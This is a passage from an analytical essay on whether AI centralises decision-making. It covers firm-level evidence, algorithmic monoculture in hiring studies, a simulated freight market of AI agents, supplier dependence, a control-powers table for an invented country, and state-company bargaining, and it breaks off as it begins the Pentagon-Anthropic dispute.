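- Laws on competition, data protection and professional licensing can keep decisions apart. People may also simply want a human judge to pass sentence.

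They reply that such cases should account for less and less of the economy as AI learns from fewer examples and communication gets faster. They expect this decline to be uneven, because local decisions are especially valuable in turbulent times. The reply is convincing for human skill, where it follows almost directly from their definition of transformative AI. It doesn't address the last item on the list, because a law that requires a human judge stays in force even if a model gets better at predicting sentences.

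*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) uses a different kind of model, in which the outcome depends on how skilled the AI is and whether it can work alone. Workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to more knowledgeable "solvers". If each question takes a solver half a unit of time and workers can solve 80% of their problems, one solver can support 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 workers, or 20 if workers can solve 90%.

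An AI with the knowledge of an ordinary worker takes over routine work and moves some people into problem-solving. An AI with the knowledge of a problem-solver answers questions from the least knowledgeable workers, and some human problem-solvers go back to routine work. If the AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people benefit most, but total output is lower than with an AI that can also work by itself.

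Workers who can ask an AI system need their superiors less often, but this apparent move to the edge doesn't make them more independent of each other if they all use the same model. Ide and Talamàs assume that all firms do use the same AI, because computing power goes to whichever model performs best. Advice that used to come from thousands of different superiors would then come from one model.

### Evidence from earlier technology

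The clearest example of centralisation dates from the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, built a computer system at headquarters and used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. In a magazine interview that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote, its co-founder Debbi Fields said "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central category managers came to decide what each store stocked and how much.

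These cases show that information technology can take decisions away from local managers, but not how often it does, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig picked them as striking illustrations. They also point to market concentration, with the four largest American retailers going from less than 15% of sales in the 1970s to over 40% today. But market share is a poor measure of who decides inside a company, since a chain can double its sales while giving its branches more freedom.

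*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) directly measured where decisions are made. It starts by contrasting two jobs. A century ago, an ambassador made major decisions alone because asking the government at home took too long. Easier communication has made the job more like a spokesperson's. Nurses can now diagnose many conditions that once needed a doctor because information is easier to look up. So technology that makes it easier to ask the boss should centralise decisions, and technology that makes it easier to find the answer should decentralise them.

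To test this, the researchers combined a 2006 survey of plant managers with data on the software their companies used. The sample covered about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without head office's approval, and who really decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The interviewers knew nothing about the firm's performance, and the managers didn't know anyone was scoring their answers.

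Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which puts orders, stocks, machine failures and finances into one shared database. They had less autonomy in firms with an intranet, an internal network that makes communication easier. Both differences were modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations. Production workers also had more say over their tasks and pace where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing, but intranets had no clear effect on how much say they had.

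Firms that trust their plant managers might be more likely to buy ERP software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP company, has its headquarters. Firms nearer to Walldorf adopted ERP more often, presumably for reasons unrelated to how they treated their managers. For intranets, they used differences in telecommunications prices between countries. The resulting estimates had the same signs as the original ones and were much larger, but Bloom and colleagues concede that both methods had less statistical power than they wanted.

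In these factories, ERP was associated with more local autonomy, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account implies that it should favour the centre because it codifies local knowledge and makes it available to headquarters. A likely explanation is that the same database also gives plant managers financial and sales information that previously stayed at headquarters, as Goldfarb's argument would suggest. The researchers also checked whether the effects were stronger where coordination should matter most, such as in multinationals and firms operating in several industries, and found no real difference.

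Forecasting software seems to have the opposite effect from ERP, moving decisions to the centre. The Kenan Institute's *Increased use of predictive analytics is re-shaping the factory floor* describes a study of more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian. Plants that used more predictive analytics gave local managers fewer decisions and spent less on those managers' pay. They also set more accurate targets and tied workers' bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to measured performance. This may be because a forecast gives headquarters something close to a finished decision, while a database still needs somebody to interpret it. Alternatively, head offices that already wanted more control may have been the ones that bought the software.

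Predictive analytics is much closer to today's AI than an ERP system is, so this is probably the best piece of evidence for centralisation. Language models are harder to place because they can answer a junior employee's question, as a reference book would, but can also summarise the reports of 500 branches for one executive.

### Evidence on firms that use modern AI

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI firms were 25% smaller, their share of managers was about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter. Investors valued them about as highly as the others. The 25% figure comes from nearly 2,900 companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Among tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies, the gap was 12%, according to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer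 workers?*.

This fits Goldfarb's prediction that small groups will be able to do what used to take departments. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) describes research consistent with this, which found that venture capitalists are making smaller investments in more companies. Simintzi, one of the researchers, summed it up as "not more jobs, but more firms". More firms means people make business decisions in more places, at least if the new firms survive.

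Inside a firm, however, a flat hierarchy can be very centralised. In a start-up with eight engineers and no middle managers, most decisions may be made by the engineers or by the founder. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper, models how AI changes levels and spans of control in an organisation, and warns against reading the model as a theory of who has authority. Kim and Koning's comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the kind of founder who chooses to build a company around it.

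Evidence from established companies is mixed too. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. All five authors worked for OpenAI, as staff or as paid contractors. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that already had it in June 2025. The paper also has data on who was using it at over 1,700 organisations six months after adoption. Use extended across all levels of seniority, and early-career employees sent far more messages than senior ones.

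Goldfarb's expectation of rapid diffusion therefore holds up well within these companies but less well across companies, since the American public companies that bought the product were larger and more valuable than those that didn't. Some of the others may have used a competitor's product, which the data wouldn't show. The number of messages people send also doesn't measure how much they decide, since a junior analyst may send 50 a day to draft a report that only her manager will act on.

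Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that researchers still need to test whether adopting AI predicts a shift in who makes decisions. For a single organisation, an assessor could start by asking Bloom and colleagues' questions before and after it adopts an AI system, such as how much a branch manager can spend without approval and who chooses new staff and new products. The assessor could also record how often managers depart from the system's recommendations and whether they have to justify doing so. Managers who keep the formal right to decide but have to explain every departure to head office will probably end up following the recommendations.

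### From firms to economies and governments

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig begin with Hayek's argument against planning an economy but model a firm. Goldfarb says he has "quibbles with the leap" between the two. He adds that, by the same logic, the possibility of decentralisation would point to a new era of entrepreneurial capitalism. Readers have good reason to be cautious about both leaps.

A firm's headquarters can look up prices that it did not set. When Walmart's managers decide whether to stock a product, they know what suppliers and competitors charge for it. Those prices reflect the decisions of millions of people outside the company. A government that planned the whole economy would have no such outside prices, which was Mises's objection, and faster processing doesn't provide them. A firm that centralises too much also tends to lose customers or managers to its competitors, which limits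 the damage, but citizens can't switch governments so easily.

The parties in the model agree on who owns what and choose the arrangement with the largest total. States, however, can tax, confiscate and forbid without each affected person's agreement, and their citizens disagree about what the total should include. Hayek wrote of using resources for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". Even if an AI system could predict very accurately whether a town would choose a new hospital wing or a new school, that would not give an official the right to choose for the town.

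Even where the model applies, a larger total can leave one side no better off. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an example of a wholesaler and a retailer who each hold knowledge the other needs. With the figures scaled up for convenience, they earn $80 together, and each is $30 better off after subtracting the cost of their effort. Then the wholesaler obtains the retailer's knowledge of local customers and hires the retailer. Revenue doubles to $160 and the combined gain rises from $60 to $80, but the wholesaler gets all of it. The retailer is still paid $40, which now only just covers the cost of working harder. This is an improvement in efficiency, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the political consequences of such centralisation depend on how far those who hold the power have to answer for it.

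The model also leaves out the AI supplier. It treats headquarters as if it had built the system that lets it process more sites. Most organisations rent their AI, so a decision that leaves the branch may end up with the supplier rather than head office, as with the banks that lend through Upstart. An assessor therefore needs to ask whether the branch or head office decides, and also whether anyone at head office could change the system's criteria without asking the supplier.

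## Testing whether separate institutions still decide separately

A head office that can change its AI system's criteria still controls its own decisions. But a job applicant or borrower usually approaches several institutions, and one rejection matters less if the next institution makes its own judgment. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many separate decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, can remove that second chance. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop.

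### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing breaks down. In their model, two employers each fill one job from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own recruiters or a shared algorithm from one vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than either team of recruiters, but it gives both employers the same ranking, including the same mistakes. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

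An invented example that follows these rules has three applicants. Ana would be worth $100,000 a year to whoever hires her, Ben $10,000, and Cal nothing. Evaluators usually rank them in that order, but sometimes they misjudge Ana and put her last. Each of the two teams of recruiters makes this mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other, and the algorithm makes it 10% of the time.

If both employers use recruiters, Ana stays unhired only when both teams misjudge her, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both use the algorithm, a single mistake is enough, so she stays unhired 10% of the time. Somebody hires Ben in every case. The two hires are therefore worth $106,000 on average with recruiters and $100,000 with the algorithm. Even so, each employer does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does:

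| Employer's choice | Average value of its hire if the rival uses recruiters | Average value of its hire if the rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | $53,000 | $49,500 |
| Algorithm | $58,500 | $50,000 |

Both employers adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with $50,000 instead of $53,000. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver.

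With these figures, the trap exists only if the algorithm's error rate is between 4% and about 10.6%. Below 4%, the algorithm misses Ana less often than two teams of recruiters do between them. Above 10.6%, an employer whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists, however good the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate evaluators disagree about who is best, each one's first choice must on average be better than its second. The employer that hires second must also do better when its rival is less accurate. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in another model sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in one case with 15 applicants it helps.

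The losses in their own examples are small. In one, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three employers, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put an upper limit on the loss for any number of employers and algorithms. Employers who choose freely get at least half of the best possible total, provided that no applicant is worth less than zero and that evaluators are, in a specific sense, more likely to order any two applicants correctly than wrongly.

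Their proof compares what employers do with the best possible arrangement. Either employers who hire earlier take at least half of the value of the best hires, or more than half is still available and each employer could get its share by switching methods. If switching helped, they would already have switched. The guarantee offers little reassurance by itself, because losing half would be a disaster for most businesses, but nothing in this literature suggests that typical losses come close to that.

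These results count only what employers gain. They don't show what happens to an applicant whom the shared algorithm misjudges.

### Four million applications through one vendor

By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used hiring algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from another vendor, pymetrics, for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, in industries from finance to warehousing. The study was the first to follow the same applicants through algorithms that many employers were using. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

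The screening worked as follows:

1. The applicant played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking.
2. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees in that job from random people in its database, using the way they played.
3. The model gave the applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend".
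4. The employer decided whom to interview. Positions received 2,404 applications on average, so recruiters were unlikely to look at people whom the model had not recommended.

Most employers therefore had their own models, trained on their own staff, and only 42 models served more than one employer. The employers shared the vendor, its method and the applicant's game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

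The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Being turned down by every institution one applies to is called systemic rejection. Bommasani and colleagues don't know whom the employers hired, so they treat a missing recommendation as a rejection. That seems reasonable when a recruiter has thousands of applications to review.

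### Ten rejections out of ten

An assessor can test whether institutions decide separately by comparing the observed rate of systemic rejection with the rate expected if they did. If each position independently rejects 41.8% of applicants, the chance that an applicant is rejected from all ten is 0.418¹⁰, or about 0.016%. The observed rate is 4%, roughly 250 times as high.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 21 people. If decisions were independent, the expected number would be fewer than one. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. Independent decisions would produce a rate of 0.418⁴ = 3.1%, but the actual rate was 10%.

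Using the average rejection rate makes the prediction a little too low, because some positions are much harder to get than others. Bommasani and colleagues use each position's own rate instead. The observed rate still exceeds the prediction for every number of applications they examined, by much more than chance could explain.

The test also assumes that all applicants to a position have the same chance. Suppose that employers judge independently, but 15% of applicants face an 88% chance of rejection at every position, and everyone else faces about 34%. The average rejection rate is still about 42%, but 4.2% of applicants would be rejected ten times out of ten (0.15 × 0.88¹⁰) without any shared algorithm. These figures are invented to match the result, and nobody knows how much applicants really differed, but they show that systemic rejection alone can't prove that employers share an algorithm.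 People who apply ten times may also be unusual, for instance because those who succeed early stop applying.

Bommasani and colleagues compare the vendor's data with an earlier experiment, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies that used a mixture of screening methods. The independence calculation predicted systemic rejection well in that experiment. However, the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, apart from traits such as race and gender that they wanted to study. This removed most of the differences between applicants, and those differences could explain the gap at pymetrics. The comparison therefore shows that the calculation works for similar applicants, but not how much of the gap is due to the vendor.

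The researchers also ran a simulation, which is more informative. Pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and 939 people had usable results. At least 52 models, about 11%, recommended each of them. So some models would probably have recommended the people who, in reality, failed everywhere they applied.

Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to positions that similar applicants had applied to, about 145 models on average, and drew from these at random. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if decisions had been independent. Getting an interview would take more applications, since a recommendation only puts the application in front of a recruiter.

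The simulation deals with two of the alternative explanations. Everyone in it applies the same number of times, so differences in how often people apply no longer matter, and drawing positions at random reduces the effect of applying to the wrong jobs. But some people still score better than others with nearly all the models, and Bommasani and colleagues have no separate measure of the applicants' ability. The difference between 25 and 10 therefore combines real differences in ability with errors that the models share.

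The stored game results are a likely source of shared errors. If someone plays badly because of a headache, every pymetrics client they apply to for most of a year will use that result, whereas separate employers would each have tested them on a different day. A better study would follow the same applicants through employers that share a vendor and employers that don't. If two employers with the same vendor agree about the same people much more often than two employers with different vendors, differences between applicants can't fully explain the agreement.

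### Racial disparities that averages hide

Under the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to look for adverse impact, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% from Black people, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 80% threshold.

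The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, as the rule intends. They found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants at 5.3%. Those positions received 25.9% of Black people's applications and 14.7% of Asian people's. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group at each of these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

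These disparities arose even though the games didn't ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and the analysis leaves out positions where too few did, so the researchers think the true totals are higher. Adverse impact can lead to an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

The disparities are serious, but they are weaker evidence about monoculture than the repeated rejections, because separate employers can discriminate too. Kline and his co-authors found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions in their experiment. A shared vendor clearly adds a way to hide disparities, because it can publish an average across many employers that looks acceptable.

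### The case for monoculture

Raghavan, who helped to start this debate, has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It covers three objections, about exclusion, people's ability to improve their chances, and information.

On exclusion, they reply that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether employers use one algorithm or 90. If nothing is known about the algorithms, sharing one also doesn't make any given person more likely to be left out. With three candidates and two jobs, a single algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and a particular candidate misses out in two of them, or one third. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and the candidate misses out in 12, which is also one third.

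This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture must cause more unemployment. It doesn't remove the burden of sending 25 applications instead of 10, or the harm of a longer spell without work. It also depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every institution admits anyone above a fixed score, more people succeed under separate algorithms. They think lending is roughly like hiring because lenders have a certain amount to lend. That is doubtful, since investors who fund loans through a marketplace such as Upstart can buy bonds instead if too few borrowers qualify. The exclusion objection therefore seems stronger for credit than for jobs.

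The evidence is mixed on whether a shared algorithm makes it easier for people to improve their chances. A single algorithm gives applicants one target to game, but separate ones reward people who have the means to send more applications. Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that if a platform scores people once and forwards the result to every employer, an applicant can't learn from a rejection and do better next time. They dismiss it partly because it targets a "caricatured monoculture" that ignores anything people can change. Yet pymetrics came close to this case by reusing game results for 330 days. The objection holds against that practice, though a vendor could meet it by letting people retake the test.

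The objections about information are stronger. Employers who each make their own estimate collectively know more than employers who all rely on a single estimate of the same quality. Hedden and Raghavan confirmed this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, where separate algorithms led to better hires than one ordinary shared algorithm, though a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. They concede that building one may be impractical, because somebody would have to pay for and collect every separate estimate. They add that real employers' errors overlap even without a shared algorithm, which reduces the advantage of deciding separately.

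They find the exploration argument perhaps the most compelling. An institution learns how good an option is only by trying it. If everyone shares the same information and always picks what looks best, an option with an unlucky start may never get another try. Separate groups won't all have the same bad luck with it, so one of them will probably keep trying it. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms again made better hires than an ordinary shared one, and an outside observer could better identify the best candidates afterwards. Pooling everyone's initial information removed the shared algorithm's disadvantage here too.

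Online platforms experiment deliberately, and employers can't all hire the same person, so some have to try others. A lender has less reason to experiment, and it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If every lender refuses the same kind of borrower, no lender collects the data that would reveal a mistake.

### AI agents that all pick the same carrier

The rules of a market can break up agreement among algorithms, and Hedden and Raghavan's point about fixed numbers of jobs is one case of this. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, tested the broader effect in a simulated freight market. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to move, chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. The agents ran on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each trucking company could take only a limited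 load per day, and its price rose when it had to turn customers away. An agent whose first choice was full got its second or third.

On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices in the standard set-up, which used OpenAI's model. For any given set of carriers, all three companies' models had the same favourite. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share had fallen to 42%, still about 2.4 times the share expected from random choice. In one run, the first-day favourite fell from 74% of first choices to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum.

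When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost customers more slowly but ended up with about the same share. They conclude that capacity limits were the main reason customers spread out, while prices determined how quickly they did. The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and halved the agents' clients' gain from trading.

Using models from three companies instead of one made no clear difference. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for the AI suppliers fell from 10,000 to about 3,300, but the agents' choices remained almost as concentrated. A simple change to the market, showing agents how much capacity each carrier had left, worked much better. The top three carriers' final share was 29%, compared with 46% without this information, and the clients' gain doubled.

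Ezaki and colleagues gave all 50 agents the same instructions, apart from a stated priority such as cost or reliability. They regard the first-day agreement as an upper bound, since real companies would write different instructions and use different tools. The simulated market is also far simpler than a real one, but it still gives an assessor good reason to ask what happens to the people or firms at the back of the queue. When a carrier is full, its customers go to other carriers, and when a vacancy is filled, the remaining candidates go to other employers. Nothing similar happens when several banks refuse the same borrower, because no bank has run out of capacity.

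### When a shared supplier fails

Shared infrastructure can also make institutions fail together, even if they make decisions in completely different ways. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services as different as Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and Britain's Lloyds Bank. Amazon traced the fault to the software that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, one of its databases. Amazon ran several copies of this software as a safeguard. One copy, running late, overwrote the current address record with an old one, which a clean-up step then deleted, leaving the record blank. Other programs could no longer find the database. Amazon restored the address in about three hours, but some services that depended on the database didn't recover until the afternoon.

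These companies could fail on the same morning because they depended on one database in one region, some perhaps through other suppliers without knowing it. An assessor could not have learned this from Amazon's market share. The evidence for a common cause is strong in this case because Amazon identified the component that failed and explained how the failure spread.

A cluster of outages is much weaker evidence, because several can easily fall in the same week by coincidence. If 500 organisations are large enough for their outages to make the news, and each has a serious one every two years, there will be about five in an average week even if they are unconnected. To show that a shared supplier was responsible, an assessor needs to find the component that failed, then check that the affected organisations used it and that similar organisations that didn't use it kept working.

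### Uniform decisions that nobody directs

Ordinary technical habits can lead separate institutions to similar decisions, even if nobody coordinates them. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on a common situation in which many different models perform a task about equally well. Developers could therefore build models that differ in whom they reject. In practice, they often adopt popular models and standard settings without checking whether these suit the task. Ganesh and colleagues argue that such conventional choices make separately built models behave alike.

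Shared data has a similar effect, and retraining doesn't always help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why several models trained on one dataset may all fail the same person. Sometimes the mistake comes from random steps in training, so retraining each model with different random numbers can make their errors differ. In other cases the data contains nobody like that person, and only more data helps. If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 records misses it completely 37% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 misses it 0.7% of the time. Ten banks that each train a model on the same small sample may all refuse that group, although none intended to or copied another.

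Uniform decisions do not prove that a supplier controls them. Pymetrics trained each employer's model on the gameplay of staff that the employer chose, and there is no sign that anybody planned for some applicants to fail everywhere. Pymetrics could have changed this, since a new game or a different cut-off would have affected all 156 employers. An applicant rejected by ten employers could have appealed to all ten, but each could reverse only its own rejection and could not see the other nine.

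## Finding who can set, stop or withdraw the system

Pymetrics and its clients each had some say over who got hired. It makes little sense to ask which of them "had control", because control over an automated system is a bundle of separate powers, and different parties often hold them. An assessor can put the same five questions to every candidate:

1. Can it change how the system behaves, for instance by retraining the model or moving a threshold?
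2. Can it see the system's decisions?
3. Can it block or reverse one of them?
4. Can it cut off the service?
5. Can it replace the supplier, and how long would that take?

It also helps to ask when a party last used a power and what happened next. An agency that has never switched suppliers probably doesn't know how long a switch would take.

### A tax agency and a bank with the same supplier

Lorvia is an invented country. Its tax agency uses a language model to check refund claims, and its largest bank uses the same model to assess business loans. The model's developer and the cloud company that runs it are both based in a much bigger foreign country. When a claim looks suspicious, the system automatically freezes a refund under $2,000 and passes a larger one to an official. At the bank, a loan officer signs every decision.

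| Candidate | Change the system | See its decisions | Block one decision | Cut off service | Replace the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes, for agency and bank at once | Only to investigate misuse | No | Yes, with 30 days' notice | No |
| Cloud company | No | No, it holds only encrypted data | No | Yes, with 30 days' notice | No |
| Developer's investors | Only through the board | No | No | Only through the board | No |
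| Tax agency | Partly, through instructions and thresholds | Yes, its own | Yes, its own | For itself | Yes, in nine months |
| Bank | Partly, through instructions and thresholds | Yes, its own | Yes, its own | For itself | Yes, in six weeks |
| Lorvian government | Yes, by law | Yes, by inspection | Afterwards, through the courts | Yes, by a ban | Yes, by ordering a switch |
| Foreign government | By pressure on the developer | In some criminal cases | No | Yes, by export controls or sanctions | No |
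| The AI system | No | It processes all of them | Freezes small refunds until the taxpayer appeals | No | No |

The Lorvian government comes closest to holding all five powers, but it would need a new law or a court case to use most of them. Only the government could routinely compare the two institutions' decisions to find out whether the same shopkeepers were losing both their refunds and their loans.

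The table doesn't show how strong each power is. Suppose the agency's system checks 100,000 claims a month, and officials could check 40,000 by hand. If the developer gives 30 days' notice and a replacement takes nine months, the agency would go eight months without a system. Each month 60,000 claims would go unchecked, for a total of 480,000. The bank, which tested a second model last year, would be without a system for less than two weeks. The developer therefore has much more power over the agency than over the bank, although both signed the same contract.

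### Developers, clouds and chips

The developer of a closed model can change how the model behaves for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model lacks most of this power, because customers can keep running the version they downloaded, though probably on rented chips.

A cloud company can cut off a customer without looking at the customer's data. In September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's data. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out weeks earlier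 and planned to use Amazon instead. If so, Microsoft could withdraw its own services but couldn't stop the surveillance, because the unit could switch to another provider.

Two months earlier, Microsoft had suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Reuters reported that Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and that Microsoft restored the services within days. The services were email and office tools, not AI, but the case matters for a country like Lorvia because an American supplier cut off an Indian company over a European decision. An assessor who had checked only the laws of the supplier's home country would have missed that risk.

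Chip companies' power takes effect more slowly. If a chip designer stopped selling to Lorvia, the chips already there would keep running, so the country would fall behind over several years.

### Investors and the institutions that use AI

Investors can replace a developer's managers or refuse it money, but they can't release a frozen refund. They matter most to companies that spend more than they earn. Anthropic reduced its dependence on any single backer in November 2026, when it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held stakes worth $433 billion at the end of the first day of trading. That figure doesn't show who can outvote whom, which depends on the voting rights attached to each class of shares.

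The institutions that use AI normally have the best view of individual decisions and the clearest right to reverse them. They have less control over how the system is set. A bank can choose its thresholds, but if the developer updates the model, applicants who would have passed in March may fail in April under the same thresholds. The bank would regain much of that control if its contract let it keep the old version for a year and rerun past applications on the new one.

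### How firms and states bargain

Governments regulate AI companies but also bargain with them, because they want investment and need the technology. Lobbying is the most visible part of this bargaining. The number of firms lobbying in the United States on AI-related issues nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, while lobbying on immigration stayed about the same, according to the World Bank's *AI's Political Impact* (2026), chapter 6 of the *World Development Report 2026*. But the AI-related category is broad. It combines science and technology, computing, and manufacturing, and counts a firm once for each issue it lobbies on, so a carmaker lobbying on tariffs could be included. Lobbying has clearly grown, but we can't tell from this count how much of the growth concerns AI, or how often the lobbyists got what they wanted. A journalistic investigation led by the Centro Latinoamericano de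 Investigación Periodística documented nearly 3,000 lobbying actions across several economies between 2012 and 2025, with a rapid rise in Latin America.

A company may not need to lobby if a government believes the company could leave. The World Bank argues that this threat is credible even when nobody voices it, because switching costs are high throughout the AI industry. Its credibility also depends on how much the company would lose by leaving. If Lorvia provides 0.1% of a developer's revenue, the developer would lose little by leaving over an unwelcome law, but it would lose much more by leaving the European Union. The threat should therefore work best against small countries. Officials also often rely on the companies they regulate to explain what the technology can do, which lets firms influence a rule before anyone drafts it.

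Governments also have strong leverage. The World Bank lists export controls, access to the domestic market, supply-chain risk designations, procurement rules and buying stakes in companies. Governments gain more leverage when a company builds something it can't move. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain because the terms agreed before construction lose their force afterwards.

A hypothetical data centre shows the size of the shift. It costs $500 million to build and would earn $120 million a year before tax for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company will build it only if it expects to pay less than $70 million a year in tax, because ($1,200 million − $500 million) ÷ 10 = $70 million. Once the data centre is built, the company could recover perhaps $100 million by selling the equipment. It is then better off staying than leaving if the tax is below $110 million a year, because ($1,200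 million − $100 million) ÷ 10 = $110 million. The government can therefore demand up to $40 million a year more than the company would have accepted before building.

Companies anticipate this, so the World Bank expects them to ask for higher returns, commit for shorter periods and transfer fewer skills, or not to invest at all. Governments try to reassure them with long-term promises, such as India's tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators. Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. Countries that compete this way may take on much of the financial risk while the companies keep most of the returns.

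The obsolescing bargain probably applies less to AI data centres than to mines or railways. Chips go out of date within a few years, and a company that feels cheated can decline to replace them. If the Lorvian tax agency runs on the same data centre, the company can also respond to a tax rise by threatening the agency's service. A government that wants to keep its bargaining power after construction should avoid depending on a data centre it plans to tax.

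Procurement gives a state influence over terms as well as prices, but officials can abuse it. In Indonesia, investigators found that a small group of officials had rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre in exchange for kickbacks, at an estimated cost to the state of 140.8 billion rupiah. The authorities held those officials to account, but where this doesn't happen, public contracts can become a lasting exchange of favours. The World Bank cites research from several countries that found politically connected firms tended to survive, while industries with many such firms had lower growth and productivity.

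### When one state depends on another

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018. China has announced controls on rare earths and the technology to process them, but has suspended several of these controls until November 2026. Under such controls, a Lorvian minister may have an excellent contract with a chip designer and still be unable to get the chips because the designer's government has refused permission.

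States can also influence each other without using any such power. *AI's Political Impact* compares AI with genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, when states close to the European Union tended to ratify an international biosafety agreement early, and those closer to the United States ratified it late or not at all. It finds a similar pattern in the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative on technology supply chains. The signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade far more than the United States relies on them for exports. The comparison is suggestive, but the chapter acknowledges that countries may simply have wanted the investment, and a list of signatories doesn't show why they signed.

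Poorer countries have less bargaining power than their mineral wealth suggests. Ore gives little leverage to a country that can't process it. Their data is often scattered across agencies and dozens of languages, in amounts too small to justify a specialised model. They can buy chips from one power and cloud services from another, but the two may then work badly together and come with conflicting legal obligations. Storing data at home only partly protects it, because a cloud company's home country may still be able to demand it, for example in a serious criminal investigation. National self-sufficiency in AI would remove some of these dependencies, but few countries can afford it.

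### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented contest between a state and an AI supplier began over two clauses in a contract. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military but prohibited their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws the following timeline from the court's opinion:

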